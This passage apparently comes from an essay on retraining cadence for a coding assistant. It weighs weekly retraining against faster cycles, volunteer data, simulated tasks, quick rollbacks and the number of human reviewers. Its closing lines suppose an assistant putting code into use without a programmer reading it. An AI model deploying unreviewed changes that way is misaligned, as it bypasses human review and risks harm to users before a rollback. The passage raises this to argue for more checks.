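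Weekly retraining makes the supply of on-policy data much slower. The company could run a faster loop with volunteers, but if a tenth of its users volunteered, they would take ten times as long to fill a training batch. It can do the rest of its training on simulated tasks. It should roll back immediately when users notice a fault within hours, instead of waiting for the next weekly version.

A five-hour cycle like Composer's could be better if automated tests caught security holes reliably, because reviewers would then have less to read and fewer faults would reach users. With twice as many reviewers, the hypothetical company could deploy twice a week, provided it also shortened the stages. If the assistant began putting code into use without a programmer reading it, the company would need a longer interval or a separate check on each change, since a single bad edit could do harm before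 anyone could roll back the model.
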